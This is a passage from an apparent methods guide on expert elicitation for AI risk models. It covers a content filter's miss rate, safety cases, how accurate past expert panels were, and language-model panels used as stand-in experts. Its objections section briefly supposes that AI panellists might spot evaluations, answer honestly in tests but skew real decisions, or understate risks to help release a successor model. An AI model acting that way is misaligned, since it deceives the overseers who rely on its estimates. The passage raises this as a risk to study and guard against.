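| The filter is version 4 at its present threshold | Supplier's notice; high | Weekly rerun of a fixed set of requests | A new version, or an unexplained change in results |
| Two thirds of harmful requests are in English | Last year's usage logs; medium | This year's usage logs | The share falls below half |
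| Nobody has published a way past the filter | Search of security forums; low | Threat reports and incident databases | One credible report |
| Beta(2, 18) describes the miss rate | The panel's judgement; medium | The first 40-request test | 11 or more misses |

The model can help set the triggers. In the earlier example, the filter missed 5% of harmful requests in English and 20% of those in other languages. If the share of harmful requests in English falls to half, the overall miss rate is 12.5% and the forecast is 12.5 harms a year. At one third, the forecast reaches the company's limit of 15. A trigger at one half leaves some time to consult the experts before the forecast reaches that limit. For the test, the probability of 11 or more misses in 40 under Beta(2, 18) is about 4%, so a result that bad would be a good reason to look for a mistaken assumption.

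The first assumption is harder to monitor than it looks, because the filter could still be called version 4 after its supplier had changed the model inside it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. The table therefore includes a weekly rerun of the same requests.

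Jackson and colleagues' examples of triggers include the release of a much more capable AI model and the discovery of a new kind of attack. A new model could make the filter less effective even if the filter doesn't change, because users could have the model write better disguises for their requests. An expiry date is still a useful backstop, since a trigger only works if someone is watching for it. The NRC has the experts consider how long their judgements will stay valid when they review the data and again when they see the combined results.

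Someone also needs access to the information and the authority to act on it. The company sees its own usage logs but may not hear about attacks on other companies that use the same filter. The supplier may hear about those attacks but never see the risk model. Jackson and colleagues report support for having a trusted third party pass on such information, similar to NASA's system for collecting aviation safety reports.

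### How a record supports a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators may closely examine the expert judgements it relies on. The NRC planned to do this for any application to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, according to its *Branch technical position on the use of expert elicitation*.

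Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the AI service, these could be:

- **Claim:** The service causes an average of fewer than 15 harms a year.
- **Argument:** A harmful request does harm only if the filter and the reviewers both miss it, so the average is the number of requests multiplied by the two miss probabilities.
- **Evidence:** Entries F1 and R1, and the count of 500 harmful requests a year.

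Lee and colleagues include expert judgement among seven families of evidence, but they also define evidence as something that establishes facts people can trust. Entry F1 establishes that three people believed certain things about the filter. To support a claim about the filter itself, the safety case also needs an argument that these beliefs are a good guide to the filter's miss rate. The record supplies material for that argument, such as the experts' experience and interests, their scores on any seed questions, and the reviewer's comments.

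Linking the claim to the full distributions also shows that its wording is too strong. The simulation in the previous section gave a 20% chance that the true average is above 15, so the company could instead claim an 80% probability of staying below the limit, and a regulator could decide whether that is enough. After the test with 8 misses in 40, that probability fell to about 50%. With a link from the claim to entry F1, the person responsible for the safety case would know that the test had undermined the claim.

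The record also helps prevent double counting. A safety case might cite the updated forecast and the 40-request test as two independent pieces of evidence. A reviewer can see from entry F1 that the test was set aside to update the prior, so the forecast already includes its results.

Lee and colleagues propose three connected tools for keeping safety cases current. Developers would use the first to update a case after each round of design or testing, government bodies or accredited outsiders would use the second to check it, and the third would store the approved versions. For this to work with expert judgements, the analyst has to add a new version of an entry instead of overwriting the old one. If the filter fails badly in 2027, investigators will want to know what the company believed on the day it approved the launch, including C's first estimate of 0.40.

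## How accurate and repeatable judgements of controls have been

A good record lets an auditor trace Beta(2, 18) back to three people and their reasons, but the filter could still miss 3% or 30% of harmful requests. To test how well experts judge controls, someone has to record the experts' predictions and compare them with what happens. Seed questions only approximate this test, because they mostly ask experts about related facts. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk*, made the direct comparison for repairs and knew of no earlier study that had.

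### Forty-five repairs to an underwater vehicle

The ISE Explorer is a robotic submarine that surveys the sea under Arctic ice without a cable to a ship. *Polar Expeditions* (2024), a leaflet from the manufacturer, ISE, lists a continuous under-ice mission of 10 days and 1,000 km. If the vehicle fails under the ice, nobody can reach it, and most of the evidence about the cause is lost with it. The operators therefore try to repair every known fault before the vehicle goes under the ice.

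Trials in safer waters had revealed 54 faults. In January 2010, five of the vehicle's most experienced users and developers met in Halifax, Canada, for a SHELF workshop that began with training in probability. They judged how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle, and then agreed on one number, r, for the chance that the planned repair would remove the fault. The risk model multiplied each fault's chance of causing a loss by (1 − r).

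From April 2010 into 2011, two identical vehicles made 20 missions, and the engineers logged every fault. The panel met again in July 2011, with one member replaced, to say what had become of each repair. The published data have 45 entries, because some faults are missing and one appears twice. Adding up the panel's ratings and the recurrences gives:

| Panel's rating r | Entries | Failed repairs the ratings imply | Faults that recurred |
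|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 30 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| All | 45 | 12.6 | 5 |

The panel was good at ranking the repairs. When we compare a fault that recurred with one that didn't, there is an 89% chance that the panel had given the lower rating to the one that recurred, counting ties as half.

Whether the ratings were too high or too low is harder to judge. The average rating was 0.72, which implies 12 or 13 failed repairs, but only five faults came back. Taken at face value, Brito and Dawson's table suggests that the experts were too pessimistic. Yet Brito and Dawson write that their experts tended to underestimate the risks, and they cite an earlier study by Brito and Griffiths in which experts overestimated the chance that a repair works.

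### Faults that stay away without a repair

Neither reading is reliable, because a fault can fail to recur for reasons unrelated to the repair. The panel gave the repair of fault 4 a 90% chance of success. At the second meeting, it reported that the engineers had not repaired the fault at all, yet the fault never recurred. This would count as a success for the experts in a simple tally.

The missions also gave many faults little opportunity to recur. Only six of the 20 took place in the Arctic, and nine lasted less than three hours. If a fault appears only on long dives in very cold water, its repair could easily have failed without anyone noticing.

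Suppose experts give a repair a chance r of working, and an unrepaired fault has a chance s of staying quiet during the missions anyway. If the fault doesn't recur, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the repair worked = r / [r + (1 − r)s]

In the running example, engineers gave a patch a 75% chance of removing a filter fault that causes 4 harms a year. If the fault remained, three months would still pass without harm about 37% of the time. Three months without harm therefore raise the probability that the patch worked from 75% to only 89%, while a year without harm would raise it to 99%.

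A fairer test of the panel leaves out repairs that the engineers never made or replaced with something else. The ratings imply about 7 failed repairs among the remaining 32 entries, but only two of the faults recurred. If every failed repair had led to a recurrence, and the repairs had succeeded or failed independently, the chance of two or fewer recurrences would have been about 0.5%, so the ratings would look much too low.

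But a fault doesn't always recur when its repair has failed. The panel recorded no repair for five faults, and three of those recurred during the missions. If faults with failed repairs also recur 60% of the time, the chance of two or fewer recurrences rises to about 15%, and the ratings could well have been right. The 60% is very rough, particularly since two of the three faults always recurred together and share a single log entry each time. If the true figure were 10%, two recurrences would suggest about 20 failed repairs, and the experts would have been far too optimistic. We can't tell from these data whether this panel was optimistic or pessimistic.

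The engineers did not carry out 13 of the 45 repairs as the panel had described them, and in eight of those cases they did something else. Even in a small team with an expensive vehicle at stake, they carried out the agreed repair only 71% of the time. An analyst who asks experts to assume good implementation needs a figure like this for w, the probability that a control is well run.

### A formula that adds effort

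Brito and Dawson wanted to know whether the panel's rating was enough to predict recurrence, or whether other facts about the repair would help. They started with eight predictors, including whether the engineers understood the fault and whether they tested the repair, and ended up with two:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 6.67r + 0.865e + b

Here p is the probability that the fault doesn't recur on a mission, r is the panel's rating, e is the effort put into the repair, and b is a random term for differences between faults that r and e don't explain. The 5% and 95% quantiles are 3.23 and 13.1 for the first coefficient and 0.241 and 2.13 for the second. Both ranges lie above zero, so a higher rating and more effort were each associated with fewer recurrences. If b is zero, the formula gives a 1.5% chance of recurrence per mission for a repair with a rating of 0.5 and an effort of 1, and a 0.6% chance if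 the effort is doubled.

Brito and Dawson conclude that the rating alone can't serve as the probability that a fault won't recur, and that experts give effort too little weight. They compare this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to overestimate their own future performance even when their past estimates proved too optimistic. They suggest breaking each repair into subtasks before asking experts about it.

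Sorting the entries by rating and effort shows how little evidence the formula rests on:

| | Effort of 4 or less | Effort above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 0.5 or lower | 5 of 6 recurred | 0 of 9 recurred |
| Rated 0.6 or higher | 0 of 9 recurred | 0 of 21 recurred |

All the recurrences are in one corner. When two predictors separate the outcomes this cleanly, this kind of model can fit them almost equally well with a wide range of large coefficients, so the estimates become unstable. The coefficient for the panel's rating changed from −267 with all eight predictors in the model, which would mean that a higher rating made recurrence more likely, to +11.2 with four. The final formula also gives badly wrong predictions outside that corner. For a repair that the panel was certain would fail, an effort of 24 lowers the predicted chance of recurrence to about one in a billion per mission.

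The effort figures also have problems. Three of the five recurring faults were not repaired, so their effort was 0 or 1, and the effort coefficient may mostly reflect whether a fault was repaired. The panel supplied the figures after the missions, when its members could know which faults had come back. Brito and Dawson give the unit as person-months, but one entry is 320, which would be nearly 27 years of work for one person on a single fault, so hours seem more likely.

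So nobody should use these coefficients for a filter patch. An analyst can still use the idea behind them by asking about effort in advance. The engineers who gave the patch a 75% chance might say 85% if they get two weeks for it and 50% if they get an afternoon. The elicitation record should then state how much time they were promised.

### Predicting the loss of the vehicle

The same project also compared predicted with actual risk for the vehicle as a whole. In *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments* (2012), Brito, Griffiths and colleagues found a maximum error of 9% in the risk that the experts had predicted for an Arctic campaign. However, nobody can observe a vehicle's risk of loss from a few missions. The experts assessed the new data at a second workshop, so the "actual" risk presumably depends on their own judgement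 of how dangerous the new faults were. If so, the comparison is a better test of whether they foresaw the faults than of whether they understood the danger.

The study also reports that the repairs reduced risk by 11% to 24% across six missions of 31 to 336 km. The risk model calculated these reductions from the panel's ratings, so any errors in the ratings carry over to them.

Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*, checked forecasts for a different vehicle, Nereid-UI, which had no operating history when five experts assessed it in 2012. The experts judged 113 ways it could fail. They disagreed so much that Brito and Chang sorted the answers to each question into an optimistic and a pessimistic group. For a thruster failure, for example, the optimists' median was 0.2% and the pessimists' was 26.5%. The optimists' answers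 implied a 55% chance of losing the vehicle over 20 hours under ice, and the pessimists' implied 91%.

Rescaled to 5-hour missions, the optimists' answers implied about 13 successes in the 16 missions that followed, and the pessimists' about 9. Brito and Chang derived an expected 6 successes from the field results, found that only the optimists' forecast differed significantly from this, and advised operators to use pessimistic estimates for early missions. The advice may be prudent, but the test doesn't support it well. The experts had forecast the loss of the vehicle, and the vehicle must have survived the first 15 missions to go on the 16th, so even the optimists expected too many losses. However, some of the missions were only half-hour tests, which were less dangerous than the dives the experts had in mind.

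### Forecasts of treatments and trials

Medicine offers more chances to check predictions, because a randomised trial measures what an intervention does. The closest match to a test of a safety control is a British trial in 72 general practices. In some practices, pharmacists helped doctors find and correct dangerous prescriptions, while the others received only simple feedback on their errors. For *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* (2012), Hemming, Chilton and colleagues asked 15 experts, before the results were published, how much each approach would reduce three kinds of error.

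For the first error, giving certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients with a peptic ulcer, the experts expected a 40% reduction with the pharmacists and 17% with feedback alone. The odds of an error with the pharmacists would then be 0.74 times the odds without them (an odds ratio of 0.74). The trial found a slightly larger benefit. The questionnaire may have helped the experts, since it included the reductions that the trial's designers had planned for, 50% and 10%.

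On average, the experts expected the pharmacists to have similar effects on the three errors, with odds ratios of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.66. Hemming and colleagues combined these priors with the trial data and concluded that the pharmacists reduced one kind of error by about half, but that the evidence on the other two was less conclusive.

Each expert gave one range for the pharmacists and another for feedback, but nobody asked them whether a good result in one group would go with a good result in the other. The study also shows that the range for the first odds ratio depends heavily on the answer. If the two results move together, the 95% range is 0.59 to 0.95, and the pharmacists almost certainly help. If they don't, it is 0.34 to 1.63, and the pharmacists could easily make things worse.

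People forecasting their own work do less well. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of newly registered trials for the probability of three outcomes. They graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

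| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit on the main outcome | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment of patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The investigators' predictions about their treatments were no more accurate than always saying 50%, and their predictions about recruitment and timing, which they might have been expected to know best, were much worse. But as with the submarine repairs, they were better at ranking than at giving numbers. When one trial showed a significant benefit and another didn't, they had given the successful trial the higher probability about 76% of the time.

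These results probably exaggerate how badly a disinterested panel would do, because the investigators had a stake in their trials' success. Only 17% of those invited replied. A trial of a treatment that works can also miss statistical significance because it has too few patients, so the forecasts in the first row are partly about the trial's design. The results apply more directly to an engineer estimating how well their own filter works, or a manager promising that extra reviewers will be in place by March.

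Outsiders can be too hopeful as well. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* collected 773 forecasts about whether repeats of five laboratory experiments would match the original results. None of the repeats did, and the average Brier score was 0.40. This is weak evidence about skill, because all five experiments had the same outcome and someone who knew nothing about them but always gave low probabilities would have scored very well. The forecasts for the laboratory biology trial described earlier were also far too high.

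Giving people the evidence does not reliably correct their judgements. In *Interpreting systematic reviews*, participants judged the direction of a treatment's effect before and after reading a review of the research on it. Beforehand, they were right in 41.5% of cases, wrong in 30.5% and unsure in the rest. Afterwards, fewer than half of those who had been wrong reached the right conclusion, and 19% of those who had been right switched to a wrong one. This is another reason to have experts write down what the evidence shows before they give estimates.

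The errors in these studies run in different directions, so an analyst can't correct a panel's answers by shifting them all by a standard amount. The pharmacists did slightly better on one error than the experts expected, while the investigators' trials did worse than the investigators expected.

### The same questions, two groups

An analyst can check whether a second panel would give the same answer as the first, even when the true answer is unknown. The panels may well disagree if opinions in the profession are divided. Higgins, Dryden and Green (2012), in *A Bayesian elicitation of veterinary beliefs regarding systemic dry cow therapy*, asked 24 vets in five English practices how much an additional antibiotic treatment helps dairy cows. Some were confident that it works, others were confident that it doesn't, and opinions varied widely both within and between practices. The answer from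 a panel of five such vets could therefore depend heavily on who was chosen.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a workshop in which two groups answered identical questions. The questions were about an attack, not a control. A criminal gang has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware, and forecasters had put its chance of success at 25% without AI. As in the SaferAI models described earlier, the experts had to say what the chance would be if a given Cybench puzzle were the hardest that the gang's AI system could solve. After a private estimate and a short discussion within each group, the average final answers were:

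| Time the fastest human team took on the puzzle | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The average gap is 16.6 percentage points. In a risk model that multiplies this probability by the other factors, Group A's last answer would give nearly twice the expected damage of Group B's.

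The two groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI system. Both arguments are reasonable, and a panel that heard only one would not have known how much its answer depended on it.

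Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart. On the 244-minute puzzle, Group A's private estimates were 55%, 40% and 60% before discussion and 60%, 55% and 60% after. Group B's went from 35% and 32% to 33% for both. The gap between the groups' average estimates grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Someone who saw only one group's final answers might have taken their close agreement as a sign that another panel would give similar estimates.

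However, the groups were tiny. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question, and the answers to the last three puzzles come from three people in Group A and two in Group B. Even if discussion had changed nobody's answers, the two people with the lowest answers would have ended up together in Group B by chance one time in ten. The workshop can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of who was in which group.

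The experts also had only 15 minutes for each puzzle, including discussion. They took the puzzles in order of difficulty, which some said nudged them to raise their estimate each time. They asked what defences the company had and how long the gang could take, and they differed on whether the AI system could solve the puzzle reliably or had solved it once. A more precise question and a longer session would probably have narrowed the gap, though the experts would still have disagreed about what solving a puzzle proves.

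An analyst with ten experts can run this check with little extra work by splitting them into two groups of five, having each group discuss separately, and comparing the results before bringing everyone together. For the filter, one group might settle on a mean miss probability of 10% and the other on 20%. The forecasts would then be 10 and 20 harms a year, one below the company's limit of 15 and the other above it. The useful next step would be for each group to read the other's reasons.

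## Using language models as the panel

Few companies can find ten experts for every control, and running two groups doubles the number of sessions. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes. The ransomware study took its nine experts up to a month of part-time work. Lorenz and Fritz repeated it with a panel run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which took 11 minutes and cost about $11. It is harder to find out whether such answers are good enough to use.

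### How a panel of models works

Lorenz and Fritz copied the Delphi method closely. Applied to the filter, their procedure would go like this:

1. The analyst writes a role for each of five panellists, such as a malware specialist or a compliance officer. The role goes into the prompt with a description of the procedure and the form the answer should take.
2. Each panellist receives the same question and evidence pack and answers without seeing the others' answers. It gives a best estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
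3. Another copy of the language model acts as mediator. It reports the lowest, average and highest estimates and the main arguments for going higher or lower, without revealing who made them.
4. Each panellist reads this summary and either keeps its estimate or revises it.
5. The analyst takes the mean or median of the final estimates.

All five panellists can run on one language model, in separate conversations. The analyst has to decide whether to show each panellist its own earlier answers with each new question. Doing so makes related estimates more consistent, but a mistake in one answer can then affect later ones.

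### Predicting hidden test scores

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz needed questions with known answers, so they used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for AI agents. Two were Cybench and BountyBench, which SaferAI also used. In the third, CyberGym, agents try to write code that triggers 1,507 known software vulnerabilities. The researchers hid one score at a time and asked five panellists to estimate it from the other scores and from descriptions of the agents and tasks.

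| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memorised results probably don't explain this. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the two models' training data ended. Cybench is older, but when the researchers asked for its scores without supplying any other information, the models were off by 19 and 13 points.

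The overall BountyBench correlation overstates the panel's skill. Agents score far higher at patching vulnerabilities than at detecting them, so a panel can do well overall just by telling those tasks apart. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions and left only the numbers, the correlation within tasks fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing produces negative values here because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. Restoring the agents' names recovered nearly all the accuracy, while describing the benchmark hardly helped.

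A language model's training data contain a lot about well-known AI systems, but "version 4" of a company's filter has no public reputation. The evidence pack would have to provide the kind of information that the models got from the systems' names in these tests.

The tests also cover only part of the job of judging a control. They show that a panel can place one system among similar systems that took the same test. An equivalent test for filters would hide one filter's miss rate and show the panel how other filters did on the same requests. A good result would support the panel's estimate for a standard test, but not for real users, who may change their methods after every blocked request. Extrapolation is also harder. On CyberGym, the largest discrepancy arose where the hidden agent had outscored every agent the panel could see. Because the panellists answered only once, the tests can't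 show whether the mediator's summary helps.

### Agreement with human panels

Most inputs to a risk model have no published answer, so Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies in which people had made the estimates. In the malware workshop, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of Group A, while Claude Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points away from it. GPT-5.1's panel must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

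In the ransomware study, the models' probabilities were close to the human medians, except on the misread ransom question, but their counts were not. The question about the number of criminal groups had a baseline of 10. For the most capable AI, the human median was 30, while GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Opus's panel estimated 175. Both model panels gave the same kinds of reasons, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so an auditor who read only the reasons could not have told which panel gave the higher number.

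The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 with strong warming, both model panels had a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz then added newer observations to GPT-5.1's evidence, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that an analyst can update a model panel with little effort, but not that the update was the right size. The estimate for 2300 fell by a fifth on the basis of only a few years of measurements.

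SaferAI used a similar but simpler procedure to simulate the experts who supplied estimates for eight of its nine cyberattack models. Murray and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles and led it through a fixed series of steps in each role, from breaking down the benchmark task to checking what its estimated range implied. They used one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

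The team could compare the simulated experts with human experts on only one risk model, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, although the team had told them in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

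The language models' agreement with the nine people on probabilities is encouraging for controls, because the chance that a control misses is also a probability. But nobody has tested how accurate those nine people are.

### Why five roles are not five experts

The roles add little variety, although they are meant to reproduce that of a human panel. In the first round of the ransomware study, panellists with different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, compared with 4.8 points for panellists with the same role on different models. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4.

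An analyst who ran only one of these panels would see its five specialists agree almost perfectly. But switching to another company's model would have moved the answer by almost nine times the remaining spread in the specialists' answers. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from differences between models.

A role probably matters so little because it only adds a paragraph to the prompt and doesn't change what the model has learned. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, found much the same when they asked older language models for priors on typical results in psychology. Assigning roles in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference to the priors, but changing the model did. They also compared the models' priors with those of six human researchers and found that, for correlations between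 psychological measures, the two had little in common.

Using several models helps, but they aren't independent either. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked both for the coefficients of statistical models and compared the answers with values estimated from full datasets. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

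By the earlier formula for the error of an average, if each answer has an error of 6 percentage points and the correlation between answers is 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the error only to 5.9 points.

The problem is worse if the analyst treats repeated answers as separate evidence. Suppose 20 runs each return Beta(2, 18) for the filter. Adding them up as though each were based on a different set of 20 tests gives Beta(40, 360), which is equivalent to 400 tests. If the filter then misses 8 of 40 test requests, the estimated miss rate rises from 10% to only 10.9%. With a single Beta(2, 18) prior, it rises to 16.7%.

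### How far to trust the stated ranges

In the benchmark tests, the panellists' best estimates were good, but their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Other researchers have found lower rates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), a number of models gave 95% ranges for population statistics. According to Zou and Liu, the ranges from eleven models contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. The models did well on familiar topics and poorly on specialised health data. Letting them search the web made the most accurate ones worse.

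Confidence also depends on which model the analyst chooses. When Selby and colleagues asked for beta priors on 25 invented tasks, one small model occasionally gave a first parameter of 1,000 or more. An analyst who used such a prior would need thousands of tests to correct it.

The analyst can use hidden-score tests to correct the ranges. Suppose a model gives a range of 5% to 15% for the filter's miss probability. If the analyst treats this as a 90% range, the prior is about Beta(9, 84), which has the weight of more than 90 tests. But if the model's ranges for older filters contained the true value only half the time, and missed equally often on both sides, 5% and 15% are better treated as quartiles. The prior is then close to Beta(2, 18), which has the weight of 20 tests.

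### Priors for statistical models

Some researchers skip the panel and have a language model supply a statistical model's prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) had a language model reword the same request 100 ways. Each version produced a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, and the prior was a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions.

Their most convincing test was predicting urinary tract infections from home sensors monitoring 78 people with dementia, using private data that no language model could have memorised. With the language model's prior, the predictions reached their best accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard prior centred on zero. Experts could add knowledge in ordinary sentences, for instance that someone with an infection wakes more at night. This moved the prior in the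 right direction but improved the predictions only slightly, because the prior already included this pattern.

A standard prior centred on zero is easy to beat, so Zou and Liu compared language models' priors with stronger alternatives, including priors whose width is set from the data. Across 18 further problems, the language model's prior helped on six and hurt on four. The gain was clearest on New York housing data from after the models' training, where the language model's prior cut prediction errors by 5.8%. When they replaced the variables' names with labels such as "feature 1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative prior every time, so here too the model's information had come from the names.

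Much of the shared error arose because a coefficient describes the effect of one variable with the others held fixed, but the language models tended to give each variable's effect without accounting for the others. Asking for predictions instead of coefficients should avoid this mistake.

A wrong prior does less harm if its weight is set using the data. Zou and Liu kept the language model's best estimate but used the data to choose the prior's width. This cut the harm from a badly wrong estimate, measured against one standard prior, to a quarter of what it had been. The method needs some data, so it can't help with a control that nobody has tested.

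### Objections to letting AI judge AI

A panel of language models that judges an AI system's safety is in some ways judging a system like itself. Jackson and colleagues call this epistemic circularity. In the simplest case, the panel shares a weakness with the safety control it is assessing. Many filters are language models, and a request disguised well enough to get past one may look just as harmless to a panel built on a similar model. The panel would then underestimate the filter's miss rate.

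Jackson and colleagues also suggest that as AI systems become better at recognising evaluations, their answers may become biased or serve aims other than an honest estimate. For example, a low miss probability for a safety control could help justify releasing the successor to a model on the panel.

A language model may favour its own developer's filter, just as a human panellist who helped build the filter might. In both cases, an analyst can choose panellists from companies that didn't build it. The analyst can also test models for favouritism by asking them to estimate the hidden scores of several companies' systems and checking whether each model overrates its own developer's. This test would catch a steady bias, but not a model that answers honestly in tests and skews its answers only when they affect a real decision.

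Circularity matters most for rare failures, because there will be almost no test data to correct a bad prior. Companies are also most tempted to use a cheap panel of language models for these failures.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove the influence of training data, because the models learn from much of the same text. If most online material about a type of filter comes from its suppliers, every model may start from the suppliers' claim of 99%. Human experts read those claims too, but a red-teamer has also seen the filter fail. A supplier could even publish flattering material hoping that future models will learn from it.

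Finally, a regulator may not accept a model panel's estimate even if it is accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that human judgement has an institutional legitimacy that automated estimates may lack. A named expert can answer questions at a hearing and take responsibility for an estimate. However, an outsider can rarely rerun a human panel with one assumption changed, but can do this with a model panel as long as the developer still offers that version of the model.

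These objections don't rule out using model panels where the alternative is an analyst's unaided guess. SaferAI used them because few people know both AI and a particular field of risk, and Murray and colleagues made comparison with human experts a condition of using them. But the objections are a reason against treating a model panel's judgment as final when a launch depends on the control.

### Models draft, people judge what matters

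A mixed procedure uses language models for most of the inputs and people for the few that could change the decision. The first step could be to gather evidence with software. *Distribird* (2026) describes a tool that searches the scientific literature, weights each source by relevance, fits a prior and records where every number came from. Someone still has to check the sources, but that takes less time than finding them.

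Next, the analyst runs panels on models from at least two companies and tests them on questions with known answers, such as the miss rates of older filters. Cooke's method can turn the results into weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this on general-knowledge questions and found the weighting more robust than simple averaging when the researchers added unreliable panellists. Weights based on general knowledge may not apply to questions about filters.

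Suppose two model panels draft these values for the AI service:

| Input | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Harms a year, with the other input at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's miss rate | 8% | 12% | 8 and 12 |
| Reviewers' miss rate after the filter | 8% | 32% | 4 and 16 |

The company's limit is 15 harms a year, so of the two disagreements, only the one about the reviewers could change the decision. But language models share errors, so the analyst should also try values outside both drafts. If the filter misses 20%, the forecast is 20 harms a year, so people should judge the filter too. In a risk model with 50 inputs, many would pass this check, and the analyst could keep the drafts for those. It is still worth giving the experts a few of them at random to find out how good the drafts are.

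The experts answer before they see any draft, so that the models' numbers can't anchor them. They then read the models' reasons and may revise their answers. Even a small contribution from an expert can be useful. In a specialised neuroscience task in *HapBO* (2026), a language model's prior didn't speed up the search for the best experimental settings. When a human expert added one informative sentence, the search needed less than half as many trials to do as well.

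The record then keeps both answers. For the models, it needs the exact version, the prompts, the evidence and every round of estimates, including those made before the mediator's summary. The prompts should leave out details of how to get past the filter unless the company runs the model on its own computers.

The analyst runs the risk model on the experts' distribution and reports the language models' forecast beside it. Averaging the two would count some knowledge twice, since the language models learned partly from what experts have published. If the two differ widely, the analyst should look for the cause. Suppose Panel 2 gave a miss rate of 32%, based on the argument that reviewers tire late in a shift. If the experts had not considered shifts, the analyst should put that argument to them. If Panel 2 had misread the question, the experts' 20% stands. When an audit later measures the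 reviewers' miss rate, the company can score both answers and use the result as a seed question for the next panel, whether it consists of experts or language models.

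## When to ask experts and when to set the prior another way

A panel takes time and money, and an analyst could instead enter the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), into the risk model. It treats every miss probability from 0 to 1 as equally credible. Another common choice is Jeffreys' prior, which for a miss probability is Beta(0.5, 0.5). The rule behind it gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or some other scale. Both priors are vague. The uniform prior carries the weight of two tests and Jeffreys' prior the weight of one, while the panel's Beta(2, 18) carries the weight of 20.

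### How much the choice matters for the filter

The table gives the filter's mean miss probability under each prior. The figures in brackets are the number of harms per year if the reviewers miss 20% of what reaches them.

| Test results | Panel's prior | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.100 (10.0) | 0.500 (50.0) | 0.500 (50.0) |
| 0 misses in 40 | 0.033 (3.3) | 0.024 (2.4) | 0.012 (1.2) |
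| 8 misses in 40 | 0.167 (16.7) | 0.214 (21.4) | 0.207 (20.7) |
| 80 misses in 400 | 0.195 (19.5) | 0.201 (20.1) | 0.201 (20.1) |

The three priors give nearly the same forecast with 400 tests, but not with 40. After a clean run of 40 tests, the panel's prior gives the highest forecast, nearly three times the one from Jeffreys' prior. An analyst who picks a vague prior to be cautious may therefore get a less cautious forecast.

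A different forecast matters only if it changes what the company does. The company will launch if it expects fewer than 15 harms a year. Some test results would support a launch under the panel's prior but not under the uniform prior:

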